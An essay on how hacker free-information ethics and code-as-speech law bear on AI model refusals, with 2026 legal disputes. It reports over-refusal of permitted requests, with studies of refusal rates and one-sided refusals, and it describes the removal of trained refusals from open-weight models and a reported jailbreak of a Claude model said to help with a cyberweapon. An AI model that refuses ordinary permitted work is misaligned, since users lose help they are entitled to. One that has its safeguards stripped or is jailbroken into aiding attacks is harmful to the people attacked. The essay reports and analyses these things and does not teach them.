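# Hacker free-information ethics and the resistance to AI refusals

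## The hacker ethic and how AI models refuse

The hacker ethic is a loose set of values that took shape among student programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s. These programmers believed that information should be free, that the way to understand a system is to work with it directly, and that people should mistrust authority. "Hacker" is used here in its older sense of a person who enjoys exploring and improving computer systems, whether or not that person ever breaks into one.

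In the 2020s, companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have trained them to decline some requests and added filters to catch others. Many programmers object, often invoking the hacker ethic in terms that earlier programmers developed in disputes over encryption, DVD copy protection and internet censorship. How well those terms fit depends on what they originally meant and on how refusals work technically.

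### What Levy wrote down

Steven Levy, an American journalist, gave the ethic its name and its standard form in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). The earliest hackers in the book are a dozen or so young men who spent their nights at the TX-0, an MIT computer that almost anyone could wander in and use. Levy drew six tenets from their habits:

- Access to computers, and to anything else that might teach a person how the world works, should be total.
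- All information should be free.
- Hackers should mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
- Hackers should judge one another by their hacking, and ignore degrees, age, race and position.
- People can create art and beauty on a computer.
- Computers can change lives for the better.

The second tenet had a practical basis. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the hackers wrote their own tools and left them in a drawer by the console, where anyone could take one and improve it. Sharing saved everyone from writing the same program again. The mistrust of authority came from IBM, whose big machine at MIT was roped off from unauthorized people. Levy also records that members of the model railroad club, where several of the hackers started, raided storerooms at night for spare parts and did not think of it as stealing, which he calls "a willful blindness".

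The list is Levy's reconstruction, as a reporter, of how a small group of MIT hackers behaved around a shared machine. He writes that they agreed on these principles silently and that "no manifestos were issued". The information they wanted free was mostly computer programs, and the people who wanted it were mostly colleagues. Anyone who argues from this ethic that a company owes every member of the public an answer to every question has to justify extending it that far.

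### "Information wants to be free"

The slogan people now attach to the ethic, "information wants to be free", came from Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. In November 1984 he helped organize the first Hackers Conference, in California, where Levy moderated a session on the ethic. Levy's anniversary essay, *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”*, recounts the exchange. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, complained that companies sometimes bury a good program because they own it and see no market for it. Brand replied that information "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", since the right information in the right place can change a person's life, but that it also "wants to be free", because distributing it kept getting cheaper. Wozniak answered, "Information should be free but your time should not."

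Levy's tenet is that information "should" be free, while Brand's version is that it "wants" to be. Brand later told Levy that he had been riffing on the tenet, but his version was an observation about prices. Copying gets cheaper while the information stays valuable, and the two pull against each other. Brand kept both halves when he repeated the point in 1987, adding that the tension "will not go away" and predicting that each new device would make it worse. He reprints that version in his own account, Long Now's *The history of “information wants to be free”*.

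Most people who quote Stewart Brand's remark that "information wants to be free" leave out the other half, that information also wants to be expensive. Siklos (2009), in *Information wants to be free and expensive*, described hearing the short version almost daily in media and technology circles, as a justification for copying other people's work. The full remark fits AI better than the slogan does, because a leading model is expensive to train but its trained parameters, once published, cost almost nothing to copy.

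### The manifestos

The first hackers wrote no manifestos, but their successors did. Richard Stallman, an MIT programmer who attended the 1984 conference, announced a free operating system in 1983 and asked for help with it in *The GNU Manifesto* (1985). He argues there that the golden rule requires people who like a program to share it with others who like it. The GNU Project, which continues the work, defines software as free, whatever its price, if users have four freedoms: to run the program, to study and change its source code, to pass on exact copies, and to pass on modified ones.

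The cypherpunks, a group of programmers and cryptographers who began meeting in 1992, wanted everyone to have strong encryption. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993), Hughes gave them the motto "Cypherpunks write code" and told critics that a widely dispersed system cannot be shut down. He also adapted Brand's phrase, writing that information "longs to be free", but he saw this as a danger. He argued that other people's talk about us spreads by itself, so anyone who wants privacy has to build it.

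Three years later the US Congress passed a telecommunications law with penalties for indecent language online. John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, responded from Davos with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told the governments of the industrial world that they had "no sovereignty where we gather", and that whatever a mind creates can now be distributed without limit and at no cost.

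The shortest of these texts is a single sentence by John Gilmore, another co-founder of the same group: "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." It reached a wide public in December 1993 through Elmer-Dewitt's *TIME* article *First Nation in Cyberspace*. In *Quote*, a post to a mailing list on language, O'Toole (2021) traced it to a book from that September. Gilmore explained in a 2007 interview, Giganews' *John Gilmore*, that he had first been talking about Usenet, an early system of discussion groups. A Usenet site might take its news from three other sites. If one of them censored an article, the article still arrived from the other two, just as it would have if the first had run out of disk space. The sentence originally described this particular design, and it was true because other sites had the same article and were willing to pass it on.

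### Strands that disagree

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, who began fieldwork among free software developers in San Francisco in 2000, warns against reading texts like these as the work of a single movement. In *Coding Freedom* (2013), she calls hackers "notoriously sectarian" and says they argue constantly over who counts as one. When she told three developers about a speech by Kevin Mitnick, who had gone to prison for breaking into computer systems, one objected that Mitnick was a "cracker", not a hacker.

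One strand is liberal in the older sense of valuing free speech, fair procedure and the rule of law. Coleman places free software in this strand. Free software developers use one liberal ideal, free speech, to criticize another, intellectual property, through licences that depend on copyright law to keep programs open. A second strand is libertarian, and its members want the state not to interfere. They include Barlow and Timothy May, the cypherpunk who wrote a *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*. The two strands conflict because the licences need courts to enforce them, which makes them of little use to people who deny that courts have any authority over them.

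Another strand is communal and runs from the drawer of shared tools at MIT to Stallman's golden rule. Its adherents disagree with the libertarians about property and selling. This split was already visible at the 1984 conference, where some of the early hackers thought software should cost nothing, while members of later generations were making a living from it. The cypherpunks also disagreed among themselves. *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022) describes a mailing list of nearly a thousand people, from anarcho-capitalists to socialists, whose common ground was opposition to government limits on encryption.

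Hackers have disagreed about whether to withhold dangerous technical information, which is close to the question that AI refusals raise. Coleman reports that some security specialists publish the full details of a software flaw, while others announce only that it exists. A small, militant faction called antisec opposed any disclosure. A programmer who thinks an AI model should not explain how to exploit a flaw can therefore also point to earlier hackers who held similar views, though fewer of them are famous.

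### What happens when a model refuses

A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what a user asks. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort responses into full compliance, partial compliance (the model does a recognizable part of the task but doesn't finish it) and non-compliance. They classify each response only by what it delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or say they will help and then don't.

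Most refusals come from training. A language model first learns from a vast body of text, and at that stage it will continue almost any text a user supplies. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, including examples of when to decline and how. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of May 2026, describes "legions of workers" who do this instructing. The training adjusts the model's parameters so that it is likely to refuse certain kinds of request. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, but no list of forbidden topics. It still answers some harmful requests, especially when users reword them, and refuses some harmless ones. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it accounts for many of the complaints.

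A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens the request before the main model receives it or the answer before the user does. If the filter finds a violation of the developer's rules, it stops the exchange, possibly before the main model has processed the request. The user may see only an error message. Li and colleagues call this "a maximally bare refusal", since no one words the refusal.

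Fallback is milder than filtering. When the service detects a sensitive request, it sends the request to a weaker model instead of its strongest one, and the weaker model answers as well as it can. A programmer who asks for help with a tricky piece of security code, for example, would get an answer, perhaps a mediocre one, where a filter would have returned nothing. It is debatable whether this counts as a refusal, since the user gets a reply but not from the model they chose. Unless the service discloses the switch, the user may blame the strong model for the poor answer.

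Li and colleagues sent 200 requests, all marked as unsafe by a standard classification of harms, to 16 models from six families and collected 3,200 responses. Another AI model sorted the responses. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the human coders 95 times about whether the model had complied. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. In 2%, an error message showed that a filter had blocked the request. Most refusals therefore came in the models' own words. Since every request was harmful, the figures don't measure how often the same models refuse harmless work, which is what most programmers complain about.

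The study also sorted refusals by the reason given. Policy-based refusals cite the developer's rules, while ethics-based refusals describe the request itself as harmful, illegal or wrong. Most of the models favoured ethics-based refusals, which, as Li and colleagues observe, shift the blame onto the user. Hackers, whose tradition begins with mistrust of authority, probably find these more irritating, because they present a company's rule, which one could argue with, as a judgment on the person asking.

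### Why labs refuse

The most obvious reason for chatbots to refuse requests is to prevent misuse. Popular chatbots will normally decline to explain how to make explosives from household items or how to plan a school shooting, according to the Michigan Public report. People have used mainstream chatbots, despite their guardrails, to plan mass violence and to produce fake sexual images of children.

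Companies also have legal reasons to make their models refuse. Some outputs are illegal to make or possess, most clearly sexual images of children. Others expose a company to claims for damages. Some parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, and such accusations can end up in court. Reputation is harder to document as a motive because companies seldom cite it, but the incentive is clear. A lab sells one model under one brand to schools, banks and hospitals, and a screenshot of a single ugly answer can spread with the company's name on it.

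These motives produce rules of very different moral weight, but a user whose request is refused usually cannot tell whether the lab feared a death, a lawsuit or an embarrassing headline. Much of the quarrel over refusals begins with that uncertainty. Defenders of refusal policies tend to think of requests about explosives, while critics think of a novelist's murder scene or a routine security test.

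### Who can enforce the rule

How much a refusal policy can achieve depends on where the model runs. Hosted models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on servers belonging to the developer or another provider, and users reach them over the internet. Every request goes through the company, so it can combine all three measures, keep records, close accounts and change the rules overnight. Users have no copy to inspect or alter, which puts them in roughly the position of an MIT student looking at IBM's machine from behind the rope.

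Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. OpenAI, Alibaba and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all released such models. The download includes any refusals the developer trained into the weights, but not the filters that run on the developer's servers. A person can run the model on a private machine with no internet connection, where the developer cannot see what anyone asks it.

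People who have a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, and in 2026 this takes far less skill than it once did. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the Michigan Public report. Supporters call these models uncensored. They are also capable. The report cites an international assessment that puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

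When a lab publishes a model's weights, enforcing limits on its use falls to others. A company that rents out access to the model can add its own filters, and a site like Hugging Face can restrict models that somebody has trained for harmful purposes. Neither measure affects a person who has already downloaded the weights. A refusal policy is therefore a rule that its author can enforce on a hosted model, but it is closer to a default setting on an open-weight one.

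Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing guardrails, told NPR that "this very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also said that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power becomes permanent. His argument is very close to Levy's third tenet, to mistrust authority and promote decentralization, with the AI labs in IBM's place. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that anybody can now run a capable model and use it "for great things and terrible things".

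### From 1984 to 2026

The arguments that Weidmann and others now bring against refusals accumulated over four decades.

- 1984: Levy publishes the hacker ethic, and Brand makes his remark about free and expensive information.
- 1985: Stallman publishes *The GNU Manifesto*.
- 1991: Philip Zimmermann releases PGP, an encryption program, free of charge, so that no later law can take it back.
- 1993: Hughes writes the cypherpunks' manifesto, Gilmore's sentence appears in print, and the US government proposes the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a spare key for the state.
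- 1996: Barlow declares the independence of cyberspace.
- 1999: A panel of US appeals judges treats the encryption code of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein as speech, and programmers begin to circulate DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs.
- 2001: The FBI arrests the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov over software that converts protected e-books, and protesters in San Francisco carry signs reading "Code Is Speech".
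- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and millions of people meet a refusing model for the first time.
- 2023: The developer Eric Hartford publishes a defence of uncensored models.
- 2026: Members of the US House of Representatives attend a demonstration of models without refusals.

People arguing over AI now use five claims from these disputes, each of which arose in a specific setting before anyone applied it to a language model.

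1. Code is speech. Programmers said this of encryption software and DVD software; some now say it of model weights, which are long lists of numbers that no human wrote.
2. Refusal is censorship. Barlow and Gilmore had governments and network operators in mind, who stopped messages between other people. A lab that trains its model to decline is limiting the output of its own product.
3. My computer should obey me. This follows from the hands-on imperative and from Stallman's freedoms, and it presupposes that the computer in question is mine.
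4. Copying defeats control. Zimmermann and Hughes relied on it for encryption programs, small enough for anyone to copy and run.
5. Restrictions disarm defenders. Opponents of the encryption controls argued that the rules weakened honest users and left criminals free to ignore them. The AI version concerns security researchers whose tools decline to help.

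## Code as speech, and whether model weights are speech

Programmers have been asking American courts to treat code as speech since 1995, and judges have mostly agreed. The programmers still lost two of the best-known cases. People who use the slogan "code is speech" tend to forget these losses, which matter more for AI than the agreement does.

### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, and putting a program on the internet, where a foreigner could download it, counted as export.

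In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, tested the rule by asking the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which ends with many pages of working encryption programs. Officials answered that the book was outside their authority. When he asked about a floppy disk with the same programs on it, they told him it was a munition.

Karn sued, and in 1996 Charles Richey, a federal judge in Washington, threw the case out. Richey was willing to assume that the programs were speech protected by the First Amendment. But he reasoned that the government had restricted the disk because of what a computer could do with it, not because of the ideas in it. Courts judge such restrictions by a fairly forgiving test called intermediate scrutiny. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary.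 Richey concluded that the export rule passed.

Daniel Bernstein had more success, for a while. As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, he devised an encryption algorithm, Snuffle, and wanted to publish the program and a paper describing it. The State Department refused him permission to publish either. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts the case in some detail because so many people who say that code is speech rely on it. The trial court held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, is speech in the same way as mathematical or musical notation. It even extended this to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into before running it.

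In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. The judges wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as economists use graphs, and they expressly left object code out of their decision. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, but before they ruled, the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. The panel's opinion, the most famous authority for "code is speech", therefore has no legal force, though other courts have continued to cite it.

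Peter Junger, who taught law in Cleveland, won a lasting ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him, much as they had told Karn, that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy containing the programs. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share information and ideas about programming. The judges added that courts must still consider a program's practical use when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. They sent the case back to the lower court because the government had since loosened the rules.

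None of the three men won a lasting judgment that the encryption controls were unconstitutional. They could eventually publish because the government relented.

### DeCSS

The idea spread well beyond cryptographers because of a dispute over films. DVDs are scrambled with a system called CSS, and the industry gave the keys only to makers of licensed players. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a short program for unscrambling DVDs that he had written with two people he knew online. Johansen said the purpose was to play DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player, but the film studios saw the program as a tool for copying.

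The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, bans distributing tools that break copy protection. Eight studios sued under it in January 2000, while a separate trade secrets suit, the *Bunner* case, went ahead in California. The studios' main target was Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted DeCSS on its website. When a judge ordered him to take it down, he linked to other sites that had it.

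David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for Corley and asked where a court would draw the line if it banned the program but permitted a description of it in English. He made the same point online with his Gallery of CSS Descramblers, which included the program itself, a line-by-line explanation in plain English, a version in an invented programming language that no computer could run, a T-shirt and a song. One programmer found a prime number that, in binary, is a compressed copy of the code. The best-known piece is a poem by the programmer Seth Schoen that explains the whole procedure in more than 450 haiku. A patient reader could write a working descrambler from the poem, so anyone who wanted to ban DeCSS had to say whether to ban the poem too.

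Two programmers became symbols of the cause after their arrests. Norwegian police searched Johansen's home in January 2000 and took him in for questioning. Norwegian courts acquitted him in 2003, both at trial and on appeal. In July 2001 FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas, where he had come to give a talk on the weak protection of Adobe's e-books. He had written the software at issue in Russia, where it was legal. He spent three weeks in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted his employer.

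Coleman's fieldwork coincided with these protests, and in *Coding Freedom* she argues that many free software developers learned the law through protest. They read statutes and court filings, analysed them on mailing lists and explained them to one another. They had already spent years arguing about software licences, and legal texts were less foreign to them because exact wording also matters in code.

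She also shows that the idea that code is speech is newer than the hacker ethic. The programmer Phil Salin made an early version of the argument in a 1991 essay against software patents. The idea became common sense among developers only around the time of the DeCSS and Sklyarov protests.

In November 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against the defendants in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, but it agreed with the protesters that code is speech. The judges held that instructions do not stop being speech just because they are in a programming language, and they accepted that DeCSS could convey information to a programmer who read it.

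The judges then upheld the ban, reasoning that DeCSS also has a function. Like a skeleton key, it lets a person open a film with a few clicks. Congress had targeted that function regardless of what the code expressed, so the judges applied the same kind of test that Richey had applied to Karn's disk, and the ban passed. It also covered Corley's links to DeCSS. This is probably the most important of the code cases for AI, because the court fully accepted the programmers' premise that code is speech and ruled against them anyway.

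### The argument for weights

Supporters of open-weight AI have taken over the reasoning of the 1990s. In 2024, after reports that the Commerce Department might put export controls on some AI systems, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a number of academics warned the government that courts might find such controls on weights in conflict with the First Amendment. They cited the code cases. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

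1. Code expresses ideas, so the First Amendment protects it.
2. A government that makes people get a licence before they publish protected expression is imposing a prior restraint, the form of censorship that American courts tolerate least.
3. Model weights are like code.
4. So the government may not make people get a licence before they publish weights.

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota and generally supports open models, rejects the conclusion. He thinks the slogan is too broad for code in general. He reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that code can be speech. Whether a particular program counts as speech depends on whether the government is regulating what the program expresses or what it does.

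He borrows an objection from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The judges in *Junger* protected source code because it is a good way to exchange ideas about programming. But handing someone a padlock is also a good way to explain how it works, and kicking someone in the shins conveys the idea of kicking. If conveying information about itself were enough to make a thing speech, everything would be speech. The objection is sound, but it does little to weaken the arguments of Bernstein or Schoen, who wrote for other people and had readers. The claim that code expresses ideas holds for code written partly for people to read.

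The point about licensing is stronger than Rozenshtein's article suggests. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* objected largely to how the licensing system worked: officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The law in *Corley* has none of these faults, since it bans a defined kind of tool and leaves judges to decide whether someone has broken the law. The objection to prior restraint therefore counts against requiring an official's permission for each release of weights, but it does not stop Congress from banning a defined kind of release. It applies only if publishing weights is protected expression.

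The argument that weights are speech depends on their likeness to code, and this is its weakest point. Rozenshtein compares a few lines of source code for a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of the programming language can follow the code, but nobody can follow the weights. At a thousand numbers to the page, even a small real-world model with seven billion parameters would fill seven million pages, and an expert who read them all would still have to run the model to find out what it does. Rozenshtein views weights as instructions to a machine. That makes them similar to object code, which the appeals judges in *Bernstein* declined to cover in their ruling.

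The prime number in Touretzky's gallery and a file of model weights are both only numbers, but the prime can be unpacked into source code that a person can read, while unpacking the weights gives more numbers.

One reply is that weights are scientific data, which can be unreadable in raw form, like the output of a seismograph. Rozenshtein grants that weights are in a sense a very compressed version of the training text, but argues that people use them mainly to make a computer produce something. He is surely right about most downloads, but some researchers download open weights to study how models work. A court might well protect the sharing of weights between researchers for that purpose without protecting general distribution.

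Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who need them in order to use a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that the file is unreadable. He sets this aside because most people use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude over the internet and never need the weights. The concession matters more in this dispute, because a user who wants a model that seldom refuses often cannot get one from the big hosted services. For that user, the right to use such a model and the right to obtain its weights are nearly the same. The argument that weights are protected as speech may therefore depend more on the rights of users than on any likeness to Bernstein's equations. The government could still answer, as it could in *Corley*, that it was regulating what the model does.

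### The export-control order of June 2026

The dispute became a practical one on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed the department's role. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

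In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts of why the government acted. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable, and that the result could help somebody operate a cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that found a handful of minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. On either account, the government acted because it thought the model did not refuse enough, which complicates the view that a lab's refusals and state censorship are a single enemy.

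The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had represented Bernstein, condemned the order while the models were still offline. In "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", EFF argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. It said that export controls invite abuse, especially when officials impose them unilaterally and without clear standards. It also cited an open letter in which security experts objected that the order took the best tools away from defenders. EFF accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules if the government applied them evenly, but complained that other models with similar abilities faced only a voluntary testing scheme.

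The appeal to the 1990s only partly works. Bernstein wanted to publish his own program and the government stopped him, whereas Anthropic keeps its models' weights secret and sells access to a service, so the question of whether weights are speech hardly comes up. The complaint about licensing does carry over. A letter that takes effect at once, with no public legal basis and no standards that another company could read in advance, has much in common with the system the Ninth Circuit panel objected to in 1999. Rozenshtein doubts that weights are speech, but he also calls the letter standardless and wants Congress to write a proper framework.

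Apart from the speech question, it is doubtful that export law reached this far. The department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. But it had never enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

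The effect of the control depends on what exactly the department was controlling. The control most easily fits weights, since they are the technology itself. But a user in Paris who sends Claude a question never receives the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would therefore apply only to the company's foreign staff, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the problem.

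The department could instead say that it was controlling the answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Software for cyberattacks can be such an item, so an answer that helped someone build it might qualify as technology. This would justify blocking some answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

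The broadest theory, that any foreign use of the model is an export, has the least support. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

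A free-speech challenge would probably have been strongest against a control on Claude's answers. The State Department blocked Bernstein's paper, written in ordinary English, as well as his program. Most of what Claude writes is also ordinary language. No human composed it, and it is far from clear whose speech it is, but a person asked for it and wants to read it. The order lasted eighteen days, too short for the courts to resolve these questions.

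### A protection for the labs

The First Amendment restrains governments, so a user whose request Claude declines cannot invoke it against Anthropic, a private company, just as a writer cannot invoke it against a magazine that rejects an article. The amendment may even protect Anthropic's decision to refuse, which critics of refusals would not welcome.

That argument came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. The military had used Claude under a policy that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February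 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress intended that label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case with EFF, the Cato Institute and two other organizations. FIRE (2026) argued that people at Anthropic choose the values they train into Claude, and that these choices, including what Claude will refuse to write, are the company's expression. The groups relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court compared online platforms' choices about content to those of newspaper editors. By this reasoning,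 the government cannot force a lab to run its model without safeguards, just as it cannot force a newspaper to print an article.

In the 1990s EFF defended a programmer's right to publish code, and in 2026 it defended a lab's right to build refusals into its models. The positions are consistent, since in both cases the government was trying to overrule whoever made the software. But they offer little help to a user who wants the law to make models more compliant. If a refusal is the lab's speech, a statute requiring labs to answer every lawful question would compel speech, and the groups would presumably have to oppose it.

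The case was an imperfect test of that theory because the disputed restrictions were mostly contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits and could not see directly how the military used its model. The government's lawyers did repeatedly cite actual refusals from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

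On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for public statements that it and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made. Hegseth announced the designation the day after Amodei published a statement rejecting the Pentagon's terms, and the official memo justifying it cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A few days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin's First Amendment reasoning rests on the public statements, which are plainly speech, so she did not have to decide whether training a model to refuse is speech as well.

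A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department acted only when the negotiations broke down. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the question of speech.

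The majority treated refusals much like a product defect. It reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the department could reasonably fear more of the same. If that view prevails, a lab may still train its model to refuse, but it will have trouble using the First Amendment to keep a government customer who objects. That is much less protection than the groups asked for. But neither court had to consider whether the government could order a lab to remove refusals from a product it sells to everybody else.

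Both cases are still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not yet decided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged from the court's record that it would probably agree. In California, the government had appealed an earlier preliminary order by Lin. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, that appeal was still pending in October before the Ninth Circuit, the court that withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion in 1999.

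## Whether a refusal is censorship

The First Amendment gives users no claim against a lab whose model refuses them, but they may still call the refusal censorship. People use the word for what churches, schools and employers do as well as for what governments do. It is also an accusation, so anyone who applies it to a chatbot should be able to explain what makes a refusal worse than an annoyance. Four questions settle most cases:

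- Who is behind the refusal: a state, a company under pressure from a state, or a company acting alone?
- What does the user go without: information and opinions, or practical help with a task?
- Is the content lawful?
- Can the user easily get the same thing elsewhere?

A refusal is censorship if a state causes it, directly or through a company, and it keeps lawful information or opinion from someone who wants it. It is still censorship if the person can find the material elsewhere, just as a banned book is censored even if smugglers sell it. When a company refuses without state involvement, the availability of alternatives matters much more. One company's refusal is a nuisance if its rivals will provide the material. If they all refuse the same lawful thing, and people depend on them, the effect comes close to a ban.

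The standard of lawfulness has to come from outside the country concerned, or a government could escape the charge of censorship by outlawing whatever it wanted to suppress. Thailand, for example, makes it a crime to insult the king. The usual standard is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A state may limit that freedom only by a clear law, for a recognized purpose such as public order, and only as far as necessary.

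### Moderation, editing and product design

Social media companies moderate by removing posts that one user wrote and others could have read, whereas a refusal removes nothing that anyone has written. Gilmore's line about the Net routing around censorship concerned messages that already existed and had a sender. When a model declines to write a limerick, there is no such message to block.

The groups that supported Anthropic in court compared a lab's choices to a newspaper editor's. But much of what people ask a chatbot for is private or goes out under their own names, and readers don't ask a newspaper to help with their own letters.

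Some refusals are product design rather than censorship, such as an airline's booking assistant declining to discuss abortion. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) left such narrow tools out of their tests of chatbots because people use them for a specific task. They hold general-purpose models to a higher standard because companies market these for information, education and research. That seems right, since "it's our product" is a poor defense of a refusal when the company invites people to ask the product about anything.

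### The case that refusals censor

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has argued the case at length. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) rely on the right to seek information. Article 19 protects people looking for ideas as well as people voicing them, so it does not matter that a refusal silences no speaker. They add that a few companies with similar rules dominate the market, which leaves a refused user with few alternatives.

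Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also point out that a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked for it. A hateful post on social media can reach thousands of people who never wanted to see it, which is much of the reason for removing it. They conclude that most limits on hate speech belong on the sites where people publish. Yet they found that chatbot companies had stricter rules than social media companies.

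One model's refusals can also affect many products. The same model may power a lab's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and an independent writing app. The Oversight Board, a group of experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that all of these may inherit the model's reluctance to write political criticism, and that their users may never learn why.

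Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave five chatbots the same 28 prompts on contested subjects. Ten prompts asked what arguments people make for a position, and 18 asked for a Facebook post taking a side. The chatbots refused 41% of the time. Four of the five wrote a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments but refused to write one against it, although 69% of Americans in a 2023 Gallup poll thought athletes should compete according to their birth gender. OpenAI's tool for checking content against its policies flagged only one of the 28 prompts, but ChatGPT refused eight.

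### The replies

Even these critics accept that a private lab is not a state. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama grant that companies have their own right to free expression and no legal duty to follow Article 19. A lab cannot fine or jail anyone for asking, and its refusal does not bind its competitors. That leaves the critics with a claim about how a powerful company ought to behave, which is reasonable but weaker than the word "censorship" suggests.

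Another reply is that a model does more than hold documents. *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025) points out that language models produce content, whereas search engines filter and rank what already exists. On this view, a refusal is more like a speechwriter turning down a commission, which deprives the client only of the speechwriter's labour, than a librarian removing a book that was available to readers.

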